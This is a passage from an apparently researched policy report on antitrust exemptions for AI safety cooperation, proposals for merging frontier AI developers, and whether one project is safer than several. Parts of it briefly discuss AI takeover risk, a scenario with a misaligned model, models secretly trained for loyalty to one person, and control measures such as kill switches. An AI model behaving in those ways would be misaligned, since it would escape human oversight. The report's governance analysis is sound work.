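Agencies can publish guidance and issue review letters without waiting for Congress. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, wants the Justice Department and the FTC to bring back their withdrawn guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with explicit safe harbors for AI safety research. Ferguson might be receptive, since he voted against withdrawing them in 2024.

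Developers with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of the plan in advance. Officials are often slow to answer, but they can move faster in an emergency. In 2020 the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and the department cleared a plan by six drugmakers to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments.

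A letter would help with joint safety tests. It would help less with an agreement to stop competing, because officials would have to approve in writing something a court might consider per se illegal, and they could change their minds later.

**An amended Cooperative Research Act.** Felstead also suggests that Congress extend the Cooperative Research Act to cover limits on output that clearly reduce a risk. He would require a transparent process, a time limit and a way to review each agreement, and might allow limits only after a specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. A pause meets these conditions, but standing down meets them only if OpenAI can resume when the time limit expires, which would be difficult if its researchers had moved to another company.

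The amendment might also protect companies less than it seems to, because the Act does not give them immunity and a safety defense can fail even under the rule of reason. Congress would therefore have to tell judges to count safety as a benefit, or make the agreements lawful outright.

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 already allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that there may be a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it. Officials then work out a voluntary agreement with the companies. After consulting the FTC's chairman, the attorney general must conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Companies that follow the agreement gain a defense against antitrust claims. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews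 it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. A plan for OpenAI to supply chips and researchers to a leading project would resemble that agreement, at least if the government considered AGI essential to defense. An agreement to slow all developers down would seem to fit less well, because the law is about production.

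The Act might also help OpenAI with its commitment to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. During an emergency, a company has a defense against a breach-of-contract claim if it broke the contract mainly because it was carrying out an agreement under the Act. But the president would have to want the agreement, and Trump has shown no sign that he does.

**Congress could impose the duty by law.** It could, for example, require every developer to pass a safety test before training a more capable model. Developers would not need an antitrust exemption to comply, because companies that separately obey a law are not conspiring with one another. One of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred this kind of regulation because, in the expert's view, the big developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to prevent harm by themselves.

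Congress could also turn the pledge into a legal duty, for example by letting a regulator decide when a rival had met the trigger. This would solve much of the enforcement problem as well as the antitrust one. But the law would be drastic, and if it made OpenAI hand over its chips or models, the company could claim compensation under the Constitution. A law that required a merger would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

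**Approval of a single merger.** The agencies can let a merger go ahead by choosing not to challenge it, or by agreeing to a settlement with conditions, such as a requirement to license models to competitors. States could still sue, but Congress can prevent this by passing a law that exempts that one merger from antitrust law. In 1966 it did this for the American Football League and the National Football League by attaching an exemption to a tax bill. The exemption applied only if the merger increased the number of teams. Two of its main supporters in Congress were from Louisiana, and New Orleans soon got a team.

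That story supports the Chamber's expert who wanted Congress to stay out because it was unlikely to produce a coherent result that helped competition. An AI merger would give lawmakers far more to bargain over, including where to put data centers.

### Aircraft patents and penicillin

The government has let competitors pool their work before, usually in wartime. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Wright-Martin and Curtiss held the most important aircraft patents, and officials feared that royalty disputes would delay military orders. At the government's urging, the manufacturers formed an association and licensed their patents to one another. Members at first paid $200 per airplane, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. The attorney general advised that the arrangement was legal.

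The manufacturers could then build aircraft without suing each other, and they continued to compete for orders. But the pool outlasted the emergency by more than half a century. In 1972 the Justice Department sued to end it, arguing that companies had less reason to invent if they had to license their inventions to competitors. A court dissolved it in 1975.

During the Second World War, officials encouraged drug companies, including Merck, Squibb and Pfizer, to share research on how to mass-produce penicillin. A 1942 law allowed the head of the War Production Board to protect cooperation from antitrust suits by certifying that the war effort required it. American penicillin production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. Sharing research does not fully explain the increase, because the government also paid for factories, and a federal laboratory in Illinois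 greatly improved the yield. After the war the companies competed and prices fell sharply.

Both cases are good precedents for assisting but rather poor ones for stopping. The government wanted more aircraft and more penicillin, so it let competitors share what they knew while they all kept producing. The aircraft pool is also a reason to put an end date in any AI exemption, since an exemption that runs "until AGI is safe" could last even longer than the pool did.

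### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Critics expect the biggest developers to use an exemption to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as a "ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Karpf's objection to industry self-regulation and the administration's remark about moats reflect a similar concern. If today's leading companies can agree on how fast to develop AI, they have little reason to choose rules that help a newcomer catch up.

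This criticism applies even more strongly to standing down. Pacing at least leaves the runner-up in business, but an exemption for standing down would mean the government was helping remove the leader's closest competitor.

The U.S. Senate bill addresses part of the criticism. It applies to companies of any size, makes them prove their good faith and still lets the attorney general intervene. But it does not require participants to admit smaller developers. It also exempts the notices to the Justice Department from public disclosure, so customers and competitors might not learn about an agreement until long after it began. Publishing each notice, with any dangerous technical details removed, would make abuse easier to spot.

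Supporters of a narrow exemption worry about what companies are too nervous to do now. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said members had not even discussed how to counter "distillation", the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs, because of antitrust concerns. The companies would all benefit from stopping foreign copying, so their silence is decent evidence that fear of liability prevents some useful cooperation. (The article's writers helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, which gives them a stake in it.)

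A Just Security article argues that agency guidance would help but would not be enough. Its example is cybersecurity, where the agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about threats. Companies remained unsure, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The article concedes that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but argues that it made companies much more certain. An exemption for agreements to stand down would have to do more, because the agreements themselves might be illegal today.

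A company that does not want to cooperate can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, quoted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies still did not cooperate with an exemption in place, it would be easier to conclude that rivalry had been the real obstacle.

Others think existing law already gives developers enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more options for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another thought explicit coordination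 needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a "slippery slope".

Miller's argument is persuasive for testing models or setting standards together, which is most of what developers say they want to do, but much less so for an agreement under which one of them stops competing. OpenAI would need an exemption mainly if the leading project wanted a binding promise from it, or if the two wanted to merge.

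### Europe would have to agree separately

An American exemption has no force in Europe, so OpenAI and the leading project could have Congress's blessing and still break EU law.

They would also find it harder to get permission in advance. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement, as the washing-machine makers did. Constantin points out that the Commission stopped granting these exemptions that year, and that its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies now have to decide for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for exemption, and defend that decision if a regulator disagrees. When Constantin wrote in September, nobody had asked the Commission for permission to coordinate on AI.

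The Commission can still give informal advice. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to an association of drugmakers whose members wanted to cooperate to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. Such a letter does not bind the courts, but developers would at least know what the Commission thought. EU lawmakers could also impose a duty on each developer, since companies do not break the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements by doing what the law compels them to do.

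## What plans exist for combining frontier AI projects?

OpenAI has never described what a combined project would look like after OpenAI joined the leader. Others have drawn up plans for combining frontier projects, nearly all of which rely on governments to bring the companies together. No government has carried out any of these plans, and several people who have written about them have serious doubts.

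### A merger run by the companies

The companies could combine on their own. In October 2026, Altman described a merger of the largest developers in which cooperating countries would receive the models. The new body would presumably use the chips its members already own. It is unclear who would run it, how the owners would divide the shares, or what would happen to smaller developers and to countries that refused to cooperate.

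Dividing the shares could be the hardest part of a merger. Developers who merge don't have to agree on who is ahead, as they would under the stop-and-assist pledge, but they do have to agree on what each company is worth, which depends largely on who they think would have won. When OpenAI's board proposed a merger to Anthropic in 2023, it had already decided who should be in charge, but Amodei still refused.

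The companies would also need a strong reason to give up their independence, such as a frightening accident, and a way around antitrust law. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a pause combined with a merger of all the companies would make AI materially safer but is probably unrealistic. It does seem unrealistic while several of the companies think they can win.

### A national project in the United States

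In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think a startup could handle superintelligence, and expected officials to step in once AI became powerful enough to alarm them. He predicted that the few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and that the government would help build a computing cluster costing around a trillion dollars.

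In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach describes Aschenbrenner's proposal as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner imagined something looser, in which AI companies and cloud providers form a joint venture with the government or work for it much as defense contractors do. He thought the companies might agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Close allies could take part, and other countries would get some of the peaceful benefits. There is no public sign that such a project has begun.

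*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project with two endings, describes a more forceful consolidation. In the ending where the United States slows down, a company called OpenBrain finds its best model is misaligned. It needs time to build a safer one, but a Chinese project is close behind. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI work of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of company leaders and government officials oversees the project, and outside researchers join its safety work.

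This plan most resembles OpenAI's pledge. The trailing developers stop competing, the leader gets their chips, and its bigger lead leaves more time for safety. But the trailing developers have no choice, and nobody asks whether they consider OpenBrain value-aligned. The AI Futures Project did not offer this ending as a recommendation, and in 2026 it recommended something quite different.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how the US government could create a national project by nationalizing the developers, starting its own project or partnering with private companies. It would then probably have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones. To persuade American companies to join, it could offer money, chips, data and help with security, and use legal orders if they refused. With other countries, it could combine offers of access to AI with threats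 of sanctions.

They also warned that a partnership meant to preserve America's lead could later become full nationalization if officials decided they wanted a decisive advantage over every other country. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence soon, oppose the whole idea. They rate its risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI as high, and prefer an international halt.

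Other writers focus on how to run a national project once it exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, separate from the people who manage those risks. Another division would monitor foreign projects and prepare for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) deals more with spies and sabotage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and moving the supply chain to America would take years, so a project that used existing suppliers might install compromised Chinese components in its data centers.

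The government could also pay for AGI without combining AI projects. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The government would fund leading AI and cloud companies through long-term contracts, and the companies could keep competing with one another.

### A partnership with America's allies

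In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the main Western companies. The allies might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France. The companies would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia.

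The partnership would start with a pilot. Customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the governments would commit to buying the next generation, build a cluster in the United States and train a single frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would build a bigger cluster for the following generation. They would decide every one to two years whether to continue, so nobody would have to commit the full cost upfront.

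The partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects only after this. Belfield would have chipmakers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, for a set period, rather than ban companies from training frontier models. A private developer could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models for its own customers. The number of Western frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

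Belfield's method is gentler than a presidential order but only partly voluntary. A developer that cannot buy the best chips will soon fall behind, whether or not it has promised to stop competing.

The US government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies would probably have no vote, but they could negotiate terms before joining and leave if they were unhappy. The threat to leave would give them some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC are essential to making advanced chips. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the costs and received limited access. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

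China would have to stay out because of the risk of espionage. The partnership could still show Chinese officials redacted risk assessments and test results, to reassure them that it was not secretly preparing an attack. The partnership's staff would face much stricter security than AI companies are used to. They might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and submit to intrusive background checks. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive some people away.

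Belfield ranks the allied partnership above both a private project and a purely American one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two similar criteria, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the partnership could become even less feasible. He thought companies might need partners because a frontier cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. If investors are willing to pay that much, companies have less reason to join.

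### A single permitted developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would jointly support it, share the benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Companies could still build narrower systems.

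OpenAI and its competitors would therefore all have to stop, whether or not the consortium hired their researchers. MAGIC is more of a goal than a plan, because it depends entirely on the moratorium, and Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to work out how countries could agree on the moratorium or what laws would enforce it.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on MAGIC and proposes an international organization to control computing resources. The organization would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did. The Community, founded in the 1950s, gave France, West Germany and their neighbors joint control of two industries they would have needed for another war. The proposal also relies on deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it gets dangerously far ahead. These threats might persuade governments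 to negotiate, but they could also start a conflict.

### The different meanings of "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. People have used its name to describe AI projects that otherwise have little in common.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread across several sites. The project would develop AI securely, safely and in the interest of the whole world. If the leading developers joined, it would be a very large consolidation.

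The European plans have a different purpose: CFG, a think tank, wants Europe to catch up with the United States and China. According to CFG's *EU needs a CERN moment*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool the EU's resources in a similar way to CERN. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes one central hub for researchers and one to five computing hubs. Carefully screened companies could help pay for it, and like-minded countries outside the EU could become partners. Participating governments and businesses would share the benefits.

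Similar ideas exist for countries outside the two AI superpowers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that governments would have to pay for such a project because these countries' capital markets are too shallow. He invites skeptical readers to treat his plan as a demonstration of why it would never work.

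These European and middle-power projects would not combine the leading companies. If one succeeded, it would add another frontier developer. That is the main complaint in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which predicts that the catch-up laboratory that politicians might actually build would do little for safety.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed international plan comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argued that Intelsat, the international organization that built and owned a global satellite communications system, was a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people would use AGI mainly for business. A fairly small group of countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under a temporary agreement, and the United States began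 with a majority of the votes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by MacAskill for such a project. It would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is even more important to that supply chain, but MacAskill does not make it a founder, to improve the chances that China will join later.

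| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% |

Voting power depends on shares, although companies and individuals cannot vote. The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which developer to hire or when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

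Requiring the founding members' agreement is the more important safeguard. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. It would still need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. But MacAskill's draft treaty includes only the two-thirds vote, so negotiators would have to add the requirement for founders' agreement.

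The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Members would forbid large training runs outside the project without its approval. A developer that failed to win the contract would have to give up frontier work, though it could buy shares. If OpenAI lost the contract, its position would be a bit like standing down in return for part of the leader's profits, except that governments would have picked the leader.

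Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Every founding government would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows it, each would also hold a piece of the encrypted models, and nobody could use the models unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These precautions are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it had built AGI.

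Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any that continued would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

To bring this about, MacAskill suggests that the other democracies first form a coalition and then bargain with Washington as a group. They could offer to share the costs and guarantee a supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. American leaders would be more likely to accept if they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, but he doubts they will expect this. He calls the plan unfinished and is almost certain that some of its details are wrong.

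### One project as a way out of a halt

The plans so far would combine developers while AI is still advancing. Governments could also limit AI development first and later create a single project as a condition for relaxing the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this idea as one of several ways to end an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used in training.

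Under this condition, the governments would set up and monitor a global project, which could train more powerful models while everyone else remained under the cap. Without competitors, the project could spend more of its resources on safety, and the governments could still restrict it if they thought it was moving too fast. Finke does not specify who would lead it or supply its chips, so governments would have to negotiate both.

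This is almost the reverse of the order in OpenAI's Charter pledge, where a developer stops because another is close to AGI. Under Finke's condition, governments have already restrained all the developers, and creating the joint project allows one group to move ahead again.

Finke gives the idea mixed ratings. It would be easy to verify that the project existed, but its existence would only roughly indicate whether AI had become safe enough to develop. The project would have little precedent and could become powerful compared with any one of the countries that created it. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing.

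Finke therefore recommends a different arrangement, in which the cap would last five years and a new organization would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

### Why "AI 2040" keeps the companies apart

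The AI Futures Project presents its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation. In the plan, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 but do not merge their AI companies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the plan works. The two governments track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models there, but must stay below a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. The plan is a form of pacing, with much stronger enforcement than the companies have proposed for themselves.

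Plan A does combine the developers' research, however. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would still own and run their data centers, but would have to make nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments public. They would keep the trained models secret to prevent theft and misuse. Members of the public could buy computing time in the same data centers and run their own experiments. Companies would have much less reason to race for better training methods, because they would immediately share any they found with their competitors.

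A merger would also remove that reason to race, but it would leave one organization in control of the best AI. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid this and calls in its report for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly and safely (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026).

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government would leave AI to private companies if it believed superintelligence was near, and was surprised that the scenario did not include a government takeover. The objection has some force, because in the same group's *AI 2027*, a president shuts down five companies' AGI projects under similar pressure. Plan A needs American leaders to be alarmed enough to make a deal with China but not to use the emergency to take over the companies.

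### How the plans compare with the pledge

OpenAI's pledge applies only once another project is ahead, and OpenAI would then decide whether to stop and assist it. Most of the other plans could begin earlier, because governments would decide which developers continue. In the table, "compelled" means that governments would force existing developers to join, stop or accept limits.

| Design | Voluntary or compelled? | National or international? | Before or after a clear leader appears? |
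|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter's pledge | Voluntary | Either | After |
| Merger led by companies | Voluntary | Either | Either |
| *Situational Awareness* | Voluntary in name, under government pressure | National, perhaps with allies | Either |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Compelled | National | After |
| Belfield's partnership | Voluntary, but outsiders may lose access to the best chips | International, allies only | Either |
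| MAGIC | Compelled | International | Either |
| European "CERN for AI" | Voluntary | International | After, in order to catch up |
| Intelsat for AGI | Voluntary for countries, compelled for developers | International | Either |
| One project after a halt | Compelled | International | Either |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Compelled limits, no merger | International | Before, in order to prevent one |

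## Is one leading project safer than several?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a forced consolidation allows more time for safety work, while the plan the group now recommends keeps the AI companies separate. A single project could be more careful than companies that are afraid of each other. But if its leaders were careless, or wanted power for themselves, outsiders would have fewer ways to stop them.

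Most of the debate is about combining every leading developer in the United States and its allies, but OpenAI's pledge would do much less. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, the two would still compete with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, so the world would get only part of the safety benefit of a single project, along with some of the concentration of power.

### What one project could do better

Suppose three American companies are a month apart, and all of them are about a year ahead of any Chinese developer. If the leader finds something alarming in its newest model, it can stop for about a month before another American company passes it. If the three merged, they could stop for most of a year. The lead over China is the same in both cases, but competition at home keeps the companies from using it. This is probably the best argument for a merger.

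The companies could also have all their safety researchers work on the same model. At present, those researchers rarely see a competitor's unreleased models. A merged project would not have to train three similar models, so it could use some of its chips for safety experiments. Many such experiments remain to be done. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

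A merger might also reduce the risk of theft. Thieves can wipe out a lead by copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If three companies each had a 20% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 49%. A merged project could be twice as likely to lose its weights as any one of those companies, and the overall risk would still be lower, at 40%.

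Finally, governments would have only one organization to deal with. A regulator could send all its inspectors to the same place. In talks with China, American officials could promise a pause and know who would have to carry it out.

### What several projects protect

People who want several projects worry about what the winner might do. If one company's leaders tried to seize power with their AI, the government could turn to another company with models of similar ability. With only one project, its leaders would control the best tools for both carrying out the plot and detecting it.

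Competitors also watch each other. They have experts who can recognize a dangerous model or a misleading safety claim, and they gain customers by exposing it. A government inspector at a merged project might be just as honest but would have no rival project to compare it with.

Customers also benefit from competition, because companies have to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, someone whose only supplier refuses to serve them or charges too much could lose access to tools that everyone else uses to work and defend themselves.

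In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants developers to spread AI's capabilities widely. He argues that people need broad access to AI to defend critical infrastructure, and that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly (a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several). Having only a few closed companies would fall well short of what he wants, so someone could reject his proposal and still prefer several developers to one.

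### Do more attempts make AI safer?

Different developers may try different safety methods, which could keep one mistaken idea from affecting every model. But more developers also make more attempts to build AGI, any of which could go wrong. Which effect is bigger depends on whether a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

As a made-up example, suppose that each AGI project has a 10% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system.

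| What causes a catastrophe | One project | Three projects with independent mistakes | Three projects that share the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad system | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| Only bad systems, with no good one to contain them | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |

Three independent attempts are almost three times as dangerous as one if a single bad system is enough to cause disaster, but far safer if a good system can contain a bad one. The right-hand column may be closer to reality than the middle one, because developers read the same research and use similar methods. If so, the number of projects makes little difference to this risk.

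The table also assumes that a merged project is no more careful than the companies that formed it. If merging cut its risk from 10% to 5%, it would do better in the top row but still much worse than three independent projects in the bottom row.

### Forethought's comparison

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines racing, concentration of power and information security. Forethought calls it a rough research note and is more confident that the answer is unclear than that it is yes or no.

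Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and a government could use regulation to limit racing between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety. Companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer products because customers want them, but only if customers can tell which products are safe.

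**Racing with China.** The merged project could use everyone's chips and get further ahead of China, which would give it more time to slow down later. But China might respond by combining its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow the American project, and China could try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. American politicians might also find it harder to allow a pause if they had created the project to beat China. Forethought therefore does not know whether a merger would increase or reduce racing between the two countries.

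**Power.** A single project would have more resources and fewer competitors to expose wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the US government, because the president and senior officials have limited attention to divide among AI companies. Forethought worries that someone could train the project's models to be secretly loyal to one person, and that few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, but Forethought thinks its rules would be less reliable than competition. For example, a monopoly could drop a policy of selling its best models, whereas a company that needs those sales to survive would keep selling.

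**Security.** A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, and the government would probably help. But it would also be a more attractive target, and thieves might attack it sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings to secure. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal from it.

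Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power and its benefits probably would not make up for that. Forethought does not expect a merger to greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover, or to do much to help the United States reach AGI before China.

Forethought's answer depends partly on how likely it thinks an AI takeover is. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field put it. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of a takeover by a quarter but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 8%. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, the merger removes two percentage points of takeover risk and adds three of dictatorship risk, so it is a bad trade. If the takeover risk starts at 40%, the merger removes ten points and adds three, so it is a good one. Two people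 who agree about a merger's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to merge, because they disagree about how likely a takeover is.

Forethought gives other reasons it could be wrong. Governments may be unable to regulate competing companies well, or to secure more than one project. China might lack the chips to speed up. Someone might design a single project with robust limits on its power, though Forethought had not seen a convincing design.

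Forethought's most useful observation may be that the quality of a project matters more than the number of projects. It would prefer a well-governed monopoly to badly regulated competitors, and well-regulated competitors to an unaccountable monopoly. Both good outcomes depend largely on the competence of the US government, and a government that can't regulate four companies may also be unable to run one large project.

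### Merging at home and racing abroad

The danger of provoking China deserves more attention than Forethought gave it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. The paper is about a race between states, so it does not consider whether OpenAI should join Anthropic. But the Chinese government might see a merger of America's best developers as a national project, even if the companies didn't call it one.

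Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that supporters of a race already make: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip factories before the Americans could finish. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

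They consider three ways an American project might avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race it. The United States might hide the project, but Chinese spies could track its energy use, construction and suppliers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, in which the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

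A bigger lead gives a merged project more time to be careful, but it also gives China more reason to attack. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a merger in order to get far ahead, and better security does not solve it. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, its lead disappears, and if they can't, China must either accept defeat or use force. A single secure site would also be easier to destroy in one attack.

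Winning the race would not necessarily protect democracy either, though supporters give this as one reason to race. The few people who controlled a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make the project hurried and secretive, so the public would have little say in how its leaders used that power.

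Katzke and Futerman still think cooperation is possible, because they see the race as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
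| **The United States races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

With these numbers, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If the value were only 3, the chance would have to be above one-half.

In another of their examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would change their decision. A merger could make such inspections easier because China would have fewer American projects to watch. But if the companies merged before anyone had agreed to inspections, China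 could reasonably take the merger as the start of a race.

The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that other countries could then keep up with the leader, so no country would gain a decisive military advantage. China would have less reason to attack a merged project, but the United States would also have less reason to create one.

### OpenAI's case for competition

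OpenAI now values competition more than it did in the pledge. In a November 30, 2026 statement, Altman and Brockman valued commercial competition partly as a protection against concentrated power. OpenAI also wrote that competition gives people choice, and that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems.

Altman and Brockman did not want competitors to go as fast as possible. Constantin reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They proposed limits on AI's capabilities relative to people's, which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

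In 2018, OpenAI's answer to a dangerous race was to have one fewer competitor. By 2026, it proposed keeping all the competitors and limiting how far they can go. Brockman has publicly defended both approaches.

The two positions can fit together, because OpenAI could value competition while AI is still fairly safe and stop competing near the end if there were no agreed limits. But OpenAI's emphasis has clearly changed, moving back toward its founders' early hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to merge with the leading project would have to explain why that no longer applied.

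Altman seems to prefer regulation to a merger. In October he told employees that he favored an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, as 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story. He called merging the big developers the "Demis plan" because Demis Hassabis had suggested something similar about a decade earlier. OpenAI's founders once feared that Hassabis might become an AGI dictator.

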